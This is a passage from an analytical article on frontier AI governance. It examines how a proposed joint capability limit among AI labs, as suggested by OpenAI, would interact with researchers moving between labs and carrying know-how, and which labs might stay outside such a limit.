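On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits for all labs in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing the next threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that cautious labs would otherwise be left behind, and says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin.

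A joint limit would affect two of the inputs. Researchers who wanted to train a more powerful model could not do so by moving to another lab under the same limit, so q should stay close to its ordinary level, with some people still moving for better pay or different colleagues. A rival already at the limit could not use their secrets to pass it, although the secrets might help it train equally capable models more cheaply. The share of the secrets it could use would therefore be small until the limit rose.

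A rival below the limit could still use the know-how to catch up. This would matter less than it does now, because the rival could not overtake the leader by more than the limit allowed. The leader would lose its commercial advantage but have less reason to fear that a careless competitor would build something much more powerful.

These benefits depend on who takes part. Suppose that four rivals each attract 5 per cent of the people who know a secret, and that three of them join the limit. If everyone who would have gone to any of the four now goes to the lab outside the limit, that lab's q rises to 20 per cent, and its chance of learning a secret known to 20 people rises from 64 to 99 per cent. Even if only half as many people leave, the chance is 88 per cent. If one major lab stays out, most of the departing know-how could therefore go to the company least willing to slow down. Meta is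 an obvious candidate. When OpenAI slowed in August, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, PYMNTS reports.

Chinese developers might also stay outside. They would probably attract fewer American researchers than Meta would, since moving to China is a much bigger step than changing jobs in California.

Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without checks, a lab that secretly exceeded the limit would also have an advantage in recruiting, because it could offer frontier work that honest labs could not. Legislation could deal with American labs that refused to join. Amodei proposes giving regulators the power to halt the training of frontier models, 爱范儿 reports. If a halt covered every American lab, researchers who wanted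 to continue that work could not do so for any employer in the country.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, to set the limit. Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, and a new reinforcement learning method can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its text prediction. A lab at the limit could therefore keep improving its models with such methods and would still want to hire people who knew them. To remove that incentive, the limit would also have to cover what models can do after reinforcement learning.

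Labs could not simply add a promise not to hire each other's researchers. In 2010 the Department of Justice made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to recruit one another's employees, which it considered a breach of competition law. Under a joint limit, researchers could still move between labs and take their know-how with them, but competitors would have less use for it.
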